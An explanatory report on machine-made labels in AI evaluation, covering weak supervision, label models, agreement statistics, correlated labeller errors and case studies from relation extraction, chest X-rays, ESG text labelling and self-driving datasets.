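# Machine-made labels in AI evaluation: weak supervision, automatic labelling and the risk of circularity

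## Labels, scores and gold standards in an evaluation dataset

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of tasks that researchers give to an AI system to measure how well it performs. Each task needs a label, which is a record of what counts as a right answer. For most of the history of machine learning, people read the question or looked at the picture and wrote the label themselves. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many datasets now get some or all of their labels from hand-written rules, software tests or other AI models. These machine-made labels contain errors, which affect the scores that people use to compare systems.

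*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong label in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The item describes 14 bags holding 28 cookies in total and mentions 86 candies as a distraction. The question is how many bags there are. The right answer is 14, but the answer key (the stored list of correct answers) has 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

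Suppose that item is in a test of ten questions whose other nine keys are right. System A answers eight questions correctly, including the cookie question, but scores 7 because its cookie answer doesn't match the key. System B answers seven of the others correctly and replies "2" about the cookies, which matches the wrong key, so it scores 8 despite giving one fewer correct answer than System A.

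A benchmark score is therefore an estimate of the true score, θ, which is the share of a system's outputs that are really correct. Researchers can compute only the measured score, p, which is the share that are correct according to the labels. For System A, θ is 80% and p is 70%. The gap is not always small. Vendrow and colleagues relabelled parts of fifteen popular benchmarks and, on most of them, traced more than half of the models' apparent failures to faulty labels or questions.

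In this report, the evaluated system is the model or program under test. A labeller is any person, rule, software test or model that produces a label.

The main attraction of a machine labeller is its price. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about 8 US cents per comment for people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and about a tenth of a cent per comment for GPT-5.2 to do it. The saving depends heavily on the model: *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a quarter of a cent per example for a self-hosted model but 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far below the 41 pence that three crowdworkers cost. Speed matters too, although in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) people needed only about a minute per example, so a model's advantage there was mostly that it can run around the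 clock. And some experts are simply scarce. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by an oncologist at up to 500 dollars an hour. The result is that machine labelling is now ordinary. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found models grading outputs in 46% of the 2025 conference papers on text generation that they examined, against 43% with human evaluation. (Models extracted those counts from the papers, with a human check on a sample.)

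### Four places where a machine can enter

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% included items generated by a language model. A badly posed question can be worse than a wrong answer key, because changing the label can't fix it. Vendrow and colleagues found a word problem that mentioned ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next, and had to discard it.

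A machine can also supply the answer key, as programs have done in radiology for years. Hospitals hold many scans, each with a radiologist's written report. A program reads the report and records whether the disease is present, and that record becomes the key for testing a system that reads the scans themselves. Rule-based programs such as CheXpert did this first, and language models increasingly do it now. Programming benchmarks usually use a set of software tests as the key and count code that passes as correct. Answer keys matter because most scoring still relies on them. Bean and colleagues found exact matching against a stored answer in 81.3% of the benchmarks they examined.

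When answers are too open-ended to match against a key, a model called a grader, or judge, can read and mark each output. Bean and colleagues found graders in 17.1% of the benchmarks they studied. This is well below the figure from Yang and colleagues, but the papers Bean and colleagues studied are older and cover many tasks with short, checkable answers.

The remaining entry point, choosing which items stay in the set, is the easiest to overlook. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B first cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 it classed as about immigration. Hakimi and colleagues then used labels from GPT-5.2 to choose 5,000 of these for people to read, aiming for roughly 40% to be hostile. People labelled all 1,200 comments set aside for evaluation, but these could not include a hostile comment that Llama had wrongly discarded, so a classifier that missed the same kind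 of comment would not score any lower. GPT-5.2 re-examined 500 of the discarded comments and found none about immigration, though Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that human readers would have made a stronger check.

One dataset can use machines at several of these points. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for instance, uses models both to generate data and to judge answers. If any of these machines is the evaluated system, or shares its errors, the evaluation becomes circular, and the score partly measures the system's resemblance to the labeller.

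### Measuring a labeller

To measure how often a labeller errs, a researcher needs more reliable labels to compare with its own. A gold label comes from the most trusted procedure available, which is usually to have several qualified people label each item and then settle their disagreements. Gold labels can still be wrong. Hakimi and colleagues used the majority vote of three or six crowdworkers as gold, and an independent expert who relabelled 120 of the comments agreed with that vote on 88.3% of them.

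Suppose an evaluated system has produced 20 outputs, and each has both a gold label and a mark from a grader.

| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: correct | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Gold label: wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

If we treat the gold labels as the truth, the true score is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The measured score is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The grader makes both kinds of mistake, but it wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, so the measured score is too high.

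Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of true positives that the labeller marks positive: here 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Specificity, q0, is the share of true negatives that it marks negative: 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Youden's J combines them:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

In the table, J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect labeller has a J of 1. A labeller that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that labels every item "correct", because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. A negative J means that the labeller does worse than chance.

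Most papers report something simpler, raw agreement: the share of items on which labeller and gold label coincide. In the table that is 9 + 7 out of 20, or 80%. The trouble is that two labellers can agree often by luck, particularly when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if they kept their overall proportions but labelled independently. Here 50% of the gold labels and 60% of the grader's marks are "correct", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

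Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, marks a stronger system that gets 90 out of 100 answers right. It accepts 81 of the right answers and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Raw agreement rises from 80% to 88%, but kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.47 because chance agreement also rises, to about 77%. J is still 0.6, since the grader has not changed. A grader that marked all 100 answers correct would agree with the gold labels 90% of the time, but its kappa and J would both be 0.

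Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed agreement and kappa for 21 model graders. On RewardBench, where each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 88% of the time and had a kappa of 0.75. The gap between agreement and kappa was far wider on MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences between chatbot answers. The grader with the highest kappa there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agreement figure for MT-Bench leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and ties are hard to match.

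Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing between graders by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because J determines how much of a true difference between two systems appears in the measured scores. The grader in the table has a J of 0.6, so it would turn a true gap of 20 points into a measured gap of 12, provided that it makes errors at the same rates on both systems. They say kappa instead measures how consistently two labellers agree when neither is the reference.

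The choice of measure can matter. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 of these and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on raw agreement (90% to 85%) and on kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from those counts), but A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49). The J result is a good argument for using A to compare systems. B is better for reading off the violation rate without correction, because it flags 11.6% of responses and A flags 19.6%, when the true rate is 8.3%.

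### Noise in training and noise in testing

Machine-made labels were popular for training models before they were common in evaluation, and experience with them in training can make them look safer than they are. Weak supervision combines cheap, error-prone sources of labels. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as relying on the hope that the volume of labels will make up for their quality.

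Training can tolerate many random label errors. A model learns through many small adjustments, each averaged over a batch of examples, so the effects of random errors largely cancel while correct labels push the model in a consistent direction. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. Training continued to work as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any particular wrong one, though heavier noise required more clean examples.

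Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a checker rewards the good ones, behaves similarly under random noise. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a mathematical model in which noise slows learning but does not change where the trained model ends up if the checker's J is above 0, while the trained model gets steadily worse if J is below 0. Their experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same turning point.

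Real errors harm training more than random ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a mathematics training set that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, and found that about 16% of its answers were right. Training on only the wrong answers gave accuracy 8 to 10% lower than training on clean data. They also corrected 600 database-query tasks by hand, 62% of which had errors, and models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5 to 12% less accurate. These results need not contradict Rad and colleagues. When a question's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer every time, so J for that question is not above 0, whatever its average over the whole set.

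So bad training labels do some harm. But Zhu and Kang could see the harm because they had a corrected training set for comparison and separate tests on which to score both models. Rolnick and colleagues also tested on data free of the noise they had added.

A test set has no such check after it, so errors in its labels go straight into the reported score. More data does not correct the score. If the grader in the table marked 20 million outputs instead of 20, the measured score would settle precisely on 60%, but the true score would still be 50%.

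The distortion can be large even with a labeller that seems good. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a model that extracts answer keys from radiology reports. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, a labeller that finds every ill patient but has a specificity of 90% also labels 900 healthy people as ill, so the key lists 1,900 cases. A perfect diagnostic system identifies only the 1,000 real cases and is scored as missing the other 900, which gives it a measured sensitivity of about 53%.

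Errors in test labels may also favour some systems over others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the errors did not change the overall rankings on the two image benchmarks they studied. On the mislabelled images alone, though, larger models did better than smaller ones by the original labels and worse by the corrected ones. The larger models had reproduced more of the systematic labelling errors, which were scored as correct under the original labels.

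## Labelling functions and the statistical model that combines them

A labelling function is a rule or model that either labels an item or abstains. The simplest machine labellers are short programs of this kind. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that finds sentences in medical papers reporting that a chemical causes a disease. The program looks for the word "causes" between the names of the chemical and the disease. It outputs "true" if the chemical comes first, outputs "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word does not appear between them.

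A labelling function can be narrow because it can abstain. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news. His name in the captions is a strong sign of an interview, but its absence means little, since people rarely repeat the name once the interview has begun. A function that checks the captions for his name should therefore vote "yes" or abstain. Other functions might run a face detector on the picture, query a database or pass on a crowdworker's answer.

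To turn these functions into labels, a researcher runs every function on every item. The results form a table with one row per item and one column per function, where each cell holds a vote or a blank. A statistical model of the votes, called a label model, then estimates each function's accuracy and combines the votes on each item into a probability.

The table below shows that last step for functions A, B and C, which are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on a task where "true" and "false" are equally common.

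| Sentence | A | B | C | Majority vote | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | 99% |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | 49% |
| 3 | true | false | – | tie | 69% |
| 4 | – | – | true | true | 70% |

Each vote for "true" multiplies the odds of "true" by the function's chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, which is 9 for A, 4 for B and 7/3 for C. Each vote for "false" divides the odds by the same number. For sentence 2 the odds are 9 ÷ 4 ÷ (7/3), or about 0.96, so the probability of "true" is 49%. A majority vote would label that sentence "false" without showing that the two labels were almost equally likely.

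The benefit of weighting the votes varies a lot. On five tasks, Ratner and colleagues found that weighting made labels 0.1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Weighting helps little when functions rarely vote on the same item, because there are few conflicts to settle, or when dozens of decent functions vote on every item, because the majority is usually right anyway. Lison, Barnes and Hubin (2021), in *skweak*, saw a bigger difference when they used 52 functions to find names, dates and sums of money in newspaper articles. Majority voting scored 0.64 and the label model 0.83 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of real items found. Their label model also took neighbouring words into account, so weighting may not explain the whole improvement.

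Snorkel produces probabilistic labels for training a second model, which can then label items that every labelling function skipped. In one case, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about a patient in whom myasthenia gravis appeared after receiving magnesium, but the second model, a neural network, still recognised that the sentence described a chemical causing a disease. Ratner and colleagues evaluated the network on a separate test set with trusted labels.

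### From patient records to functions written by language models

The statistical method is much older than the software. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when there is no known truth to check them against. In outline, the method takes the most common answers as a provisional truth and measures each observer against them. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the observers who did well. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

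Distant supervision, proposed for text in 2009, labels sentences using a database instead of human annotators. If the database records that a certain person founded a certain company and a sentence names both, the method labels the sentence as a statement of that fact. It can produce hundreds of thousands of labelled sentences, but many of the labels are wrong, because a sentence can mention a founder and a company without saying that one founded the other.

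*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) combined the two ideas. It treated databases, text patterns and human annotators as labelling functions, and used one model to estimate how often each function votes and how often its votes are right. The estimates are the values that make the observed votes most probable, so the model needs no gold labels. Snorkel implemented this method in software a year later. In its user study, models trained using experts' labelling functions performed 45.5% better, on average, than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

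Good functions take expertise to write, and newer systems give much of that work to language models. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXPONA, which gives a language model a short task description and a list of possible labels. The language model writes small programs that look for words and phrases that suggest a label. EXPONA adds functions that work from the meaning of the text, and others that are simple classifiers trained on random samples from a small labelled set. The classifiers abstain when their confidence is low. EXPONA then drops the functions that do badly on the labelled examples and passes the rest to a label model.

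Across eleven text datasets, EXPONA's functions covered 98.9% of the items on average, while earlier automatic systems covered 78.6% to 95.1%. The resulting labels had F1 scores 9 to 87% higher than those from the earlier systems. EXPONA still needs some trusted labels at the start to train the classifiers and decide which functions to keep.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

Votes alone can show which functions to trust, because accurate functions agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, provided they make mistakes independently. Fu and colleagues give a short derivation.

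Write each vote v as +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and write the unknown right answer, Y, the same way. Then v × Y is +1 whenever the function is right and −1 whenever it is wrong. The average of v × Y over many items is

a = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

The value of a is 1 for a perfect function and 0 for a coin toss. If a function's sensitivity and specificity are the same, a equals Youden's J.

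Nobody can compute a directly, because nobody knows Y. But Y × Y is always 1, so Y disappears when we multiply two functions' votes together:

v1 × v2 = (v1 × Y) × (v2 × Y)

If the two functions err independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages. Writing E12 for the average of v1 × v2, we get

E12 = a1 × a2

E12 is easy to observe. It is the share of items on which the two functions agree minus the share on which they disagree. One equation can't settle two unknowns, but a third function adds E13 = a1 × a3 and E23 = a2 × a3. If we multiply E12 by E13 and divide by E23, a2 and a3 cancel out and leave a1 squared, so

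a1 = √(E12 × E13 / E23)

Take the functions from the earlier table, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so over many items E12 comes to 0.48, E13 to 0.32 and E23 to 0.24. In other words, the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. A researcher who knows only these agreement rates can compute

a1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation recovers 80% and 70% for the other two functions. Fu and colleagues built this formula into a system called FlyingSquid, which on relatively simple tasks estimated its label model 170 times faster, on average, than earlier methods.

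Besides independence, the formula assumes that the functions are better than chance on average, because functions that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same agreement rates as functions that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. It also assumes that each function has the same error rate on true and false items. Suppose that only one item in ten is true and that three functions vote "false" on everything. Because they always agree, the formula gives each an estimated accuracy of 100%, but their real accuracy is 90% and they miss every true item. Dawid and Skene's approach can estimate separate error rates for each possible answer, which deals with milder imbalances, but no statistical method can learn much from functions whose votes never vary.

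The functions also have to be reasonably accurate, or their signal is lost in noise. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote functions to guess which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One used text patterns generated by GPT-4, and others used simple features such as length. On part of a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons, the length function was right 52.4% of the time and a readability function 52.7%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 50.13% of comparisons. Even with votes on all 169,000, chance would typically shift that rate by about 0.12 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish these functions from random guessing.

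### When labellers share their mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose that functions 1 and 2 are identical and right 70% of the time, while function 3 is independent of them and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so E12 is 1. E13 and E23 are both 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The formula gives

a1 = a2 = √(1 × 0.32 / 0.32) = 1

a3 = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32

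So the copies look perfect, and function 3 looks only 66% accurate. A label model with these estimates would follow the copies on every item and produce labels that are 70% right, whereas function 3 alone would have been 90% right. It is impossible to detect this error from the votes alone, because two perfect functions and an independent one that was right 66% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates.

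Ratner and colleagues describe an even worse case in *Snorkel*. Five functions copy each other and are right 50% of the time, while five independent functions are each right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the copies at 100% and that of the independent functions at 50%. Medical statisticians had already seen the same pattern when they compared diagnostic tests without a gold standard. Torrance (1994) found that the method underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent ones. The danger was greatest when the disease was rare and false positives were common.

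This matters for anyone who uses a panel of language models as labellers. Models from the same developer, or models trained on much of the same text, are likely to share some mistakes, and they don't have to be identical to distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose that two related models are each right 70% of the time and agree on 75% of items, when independent errors would have them agree on 58%. If the third model is independent of them and right 90% of the time, the formula estimates accuracy at 85% for each related model and 73% for the third, so the ranking is still reversed. High agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless someone has compared the members' errors with gold labels. If the evaluated system is also related to the panel, it may share those errors, which would raise its score.

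Label models can allow for dependence that people know about. In *Data Programming*, users can declare, for example, that two functions are similar or that one is meant to fix the other's mistakes. FlyingSquid avoids putting functions with a known connection into the same group of three, which works well if there are enough independent functions to form the groups. Suppose that a fourth function, independent and right 80% of the time, joins the two copies and the good function. A group of one copy, the good function and the new one gives the copy an a of √(0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48) = 0.4, which corresponds to its correct accuracy of 70%.

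Lison and colleagues instead give a function less weight the more its output overlaps with that of related functions. The weight is exp(−γ × overlap), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ at 0.69, two exact copies would each count as half a vote.

People often don't know which functions are related, so Snorkel can also search the votes for pairs of functions whose agreement isn't explained by the rest of the model. Ratner and colleagues tried this on all 125 functions that participants in their user study had written for one task, many of them probably redundant. The label model reached an F1 of 56.6 out of 100, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions alone. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which analyses the functions' source code for connections. This doesn't work for language models, because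 no code shows why they give a particular label.

Searching the votes also has a limit, because it relies on most pairs of labellers being independent. If every labeller makes the same mistake on some items, their agreement on those items looks just like agreement on the right answer. EXPONA may be somewhat exposed to this problem, since many of its classifiers learn from overlapping samples of the same small labelled set.

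Gold labels avoid this problem because they let a researcher measure each function directly. Vasudevan (2025), in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems*, did this at LinkedIn, where ten functions voted on whether a job advert was irrelevant to a search. Staff labelled 4,500 examples by hand, and these labels determined each function's weight in the label model. Vasudevan estimates that about 400 gold labels are enough to measure, to within 5 percentage points, how often a function votes a given way.

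Vasudevan's model still assumes independence, but the assumption does much less harm. In the example with two copies, the accuracies measured on gold labels would be 70% for the copies and 90% for the good function. If the copies voted "false" and the good function voted "true", the model would give "true" a probability of 62%. The correct figure, with the copies counted once, is 79%, so the model's probability is too low, but it still chooses the better function's label.

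### Relation extraction: a test set labelled by a database

Vasudevan's team also scored their new search model against the weak labeller's own predictions. Its rankings improved by 34 to 42% on that measure but got 1 to 2% worse on the original labels, which recorded how users had responded to each advert. User behaviour isn't a gold standard either, and positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11% after the launch, so some of the improvement was probably real. But the very large gain on the weak labels was mainly evidence that the search model had learned to imitate them.

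Researchers in relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as "this person runs this company" in text, relied on weakly labelled test data for about a decade. Their most popular dataset, NYT10, was built by matching facts from the Freebase database with *New York Times* articles. This method, called distant supervision, supplied both the training and test labels. Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, checked the test set by hand. They took every sentence with a relation label, plus the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a trained model rated most likely to contain a relation. Four people read each sentence without seeing the automatic label.

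In the resulting set of 9,744 sentences, 69.1% of the automatically labelled facts were correct, and the automatic labels included 33.9% of the facts that people found. The label was wrong for 53% of the pairs of names. The error rate across all of the roughly 172,000 test sentences may well be lower, because Gao and colleagues picked the "no relation" sentences most likely to be mislabelled.

The errors changed which systems looked best. The scores below combine precision and recall across many confidence thresholds, and higher is better.

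| System | Score by automatic labels | Score by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CNN (a basic neural network) | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| PCNN with attention | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| RL-DSRE | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |

RESIDE drops from first in this group to last, well below a basic network that it had seemed to beat easily. Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE and BGWA relied too heavily on name types, such as person or place. The human-labelled set contains far fewer "no relation" sentences, which probably explains part of the general rise in scores and might affect the ranking a little.

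To control for this, they scored PCNN and BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the same items with each set of labels. On the systems' most confident predictions, BERT scored clearly higher than PCNN with the automatic labels but clearly lower with the human ones.

Many of BERT's mistakes were true facts that the text does not state. For instance, a model might read a sentence about Arthur Schnitzler writing a story set in Vienna and conclude that he was born there. He was, and if the database records it, the automatic label counts the answer as correct. The opposite error was also common because the database was incomplete. *Active Testing* (2020) gives examples in which a system found a real relation but lost credit because the automatic label was "no relation".

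Gao and colleagues responded by using human labels for testing and keeping distant supervision for training. They released their human labels as a new test set for NYT10, and built the test set for a second dataset, Wiki20, from sentences that people had already labelled.

### Chest X-rays: labels from radiologists' reports

A program labelled the 112,120 chest X-rays in the public dataset ChestX-ray14 by searching radiologists' reports for keywords and for phrases that ruled a disease out. The dataset's documentation gave an expected accuracy of more than 90%. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the labels against the images, looking at 50 images with each label and accepting the label if the finding was at all plausible.

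| Label | Correct, by the designers' estimate | Correct, by looking at the images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% |

With 50 images per label, these percentages could be off by 8 to 14 points either way. A single radiologist working from compressed images, with no patient history, is also an imperfect gold standard. But the generous rule favoured the original labels, and under a rule closer to normal clinical practice the figure for an enlarged heart drops to 52%. Ordinary disagreement between doctors doesn't seem to explain the problem either. Oakden-Rayner cites another team that made its own labels for some of the images. Measured against those labels,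 individual radiologists had F1 scores of 0.35 to 0.44, while the original labels had a score of 0.288.

The emphysema result arose because the program matched the word without telling two conditions apart. Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A better program could fix this error.

Radiologists write reports for another doctor, so they leave out findings that are irrelevant or already known, and a whole report may consist of "no change compared to previous". The designers' estimates were so much higher because they measured how well their program read the reports. A better program could not recover the omitted findings, and adding more labelling functions wouldn't help much if they all read the same reports.

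Even technically correct labels can mislead. Pneumothorax had one of the most accurate labels in the set, but 80% of the images with it showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In many of these the lung already looked normal. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. A model could therefore score well by detecting drains, yet be of little use for patients who haven't been treated. Oakden-Rayner warns that such failures go unnoticed when the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, because a model that reproduces the labels' flaws gets a good score.

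Some later datasets relied more on human labelling. MURA, a set of arm and hand X-rays, used labels that radiologists had entered while reading the images, and three radiologists labelled a separate test set of 207 cases. Oakden-Rayner found the main MURA labels better than those in ChestX-ray14 but still far from perfect, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. They were weakest on worn joints, perhaps because many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. For PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 160,000 chest images, people reviewed 27% of the reports.

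*CheXpert* (2019) introduced 224,316 chest images. A program still took the labels from reports, but it could now choose "uncertain" as well as positive or negative. MIMIC-CXR, a larger dataset, uses the same program. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows that old problems remain. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the radiologist had written that there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists whether they agreed with the labels on a subset of images from both datasets, and found substantial disagreement.

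## Language models and other trained models as labellers

The program that labelled ChestX-ray14 could only apply hand-written rules. A trained model can follow a plain-language description of the task, or use patterns learned from large numbers of pictures, so it can label material where keyword matching would fail. For example, a single word rarely determines whether a sentence in a company report concerns the environment.

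### One sentence through a labelling pipeline

In *TRAE*, Lee and Kim (2026) built a pipeline for sentences of that kind. It labels each one as environmental, social or governance, the categories investors use to assess a company's conduct, or as irrelevant. In one of the sentences, a company invests in another firm, Upstream Security, to strengthen its security infrastructure.

Experts first merged the issues listed in four reporting standards into one set of labelling guidelines. Three inexpensive models (GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then each received the guidelines with the sentence to be labelled, and returned a label, a confidence score and a reason. If the item were an answer to a question, the prompt would usually include a reference answer too.

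The pipeline accepts a label without further checks if enough of the models agree on it and their confidence is high enough. The Upstream Security sentence is harder because protecting customers' data is a social issue, while managing risk is a governance issue. The pipeline sends doubtful sentences either to an expert, who can see the models' suggestions and reasons, or to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads an argument for each suggested label before deciding. Gemini labelled this one "social" because the guidelines connect security with customers' privacy, and the experts gave it the same label.

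Lee and Kim tested the pipeline on 6,000 Korean sentences that experts had already labelled. The results depend on the rule for accepting a label.

| Rule for accepting a label | Share of sentences accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels | Accuracy of all labels, with the stronger model deciding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree, confidence at least 0.9 | 41.7% | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| All three agree, confidence at least 0.7 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
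| Two of three agree, confidence at least 0.9 | 91.7% | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Two of three agree, confidence at least 0.7 | 99.5% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

The labels accepted under the strictest rule are much more accurate than those accepted under the loosest, but accuracy over the whole set is only about two points higher. The strictest rule leaves 58% of the sentences undecided, and the stronger model was right on only about 74% of those. If experts had labelled them without error instead, about 98% of the whole set would have been right. The thresholds are therefore useful mainly for choosing which labels people should check.

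Combining several answers from one model raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.2% to 79.9%, and combining answers from the three different models gave 80.2%. Repeated sampling reduces random variation, but a model that misapplies a guideline will usually do so every time. Disagreement between the models was more useful as a sign that a label might be wrong, since 87% of labels were right when all three agreed.

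Agreement among graders can still be misleading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model rewrote grading instructions to make them clearer, without seeing any human labels. The graders then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

Confidence scores are also unreliable on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tests a model called Jev. On the median task, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 38% of items, and 81.5% of those labels were right. On a task about empathy, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of items, but only 38% of those labels were right. A confidence threshold that works on one task therefore needs checking against gold labels before anyone uses it on another.

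Doubtful items can be sent to people, but *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites evidence that annotators who see a model's label tend to defer to it and don't work any faster. Its own pipeline, for historical documents, shows people two models' conflicting answers instead of a single suggestion.

### What a labeller can have that the system lacks

A labeller with the same information and ability as the system it evaluates provides little more than a second opinion. Good pipelines give the labeller some advantage, the simplest being a reference answer.

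Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions from MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 chatbot questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut them to 3. GPT-4 could solve one of the problems it misgraded when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was comparing had misled it.

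A grader sometimes needs evidence that the text doesn't contain. For example, an AI agent may report that it has repaired a program, but a grader that reads only the report can't tell whether the program works. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer graders that can run the code, open the files or look up a source before giving a verdict. Its comparison of five graders that use various extra checks found uneven gains on three benchmarks. These benchmarks may understate the benefit of the checks because they mostly test whether a grader picks the answer that people prefer, which often requires no outside evidence.

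More computing time and more data can also help a labeller, as in the labelling of recorded drives for self-driving cars. A car has to locate other road users in a fraction of a second, using only what its sensors have recorded so far. A labeller that works on the recording afterwards can run larger models and use data from later in the drive. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) introduced a pipeline of this kind, and *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used it to produce labels for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

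Suppose a cyclist rides behind a parked lorry and comes out on the other side. While the cyclist is hidden, a self-driving car has to estimate where they are. The labeller has sightings from before and after, so it can fill in the path between them. *BeyondSight* (2026) reports an average error of 24 centimetres for labels filled in this way, and 56 centimetres for labels projected forward from earlier sightings. Some of that difference may come from how long the objects were hidden, because the average error for all labels of hidden objects was 14 centimetres in the first two seconds and 111 centimetres after four to six seconds.

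*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the automatic labelling steps behind the nuPlan benchmark. A detector finds the objects in the scene, a tracker links them using both earlier and later detections, and a final stage refines each complete track. The labeller also infers whether traffic lights were red or green from the way the traffic moved.

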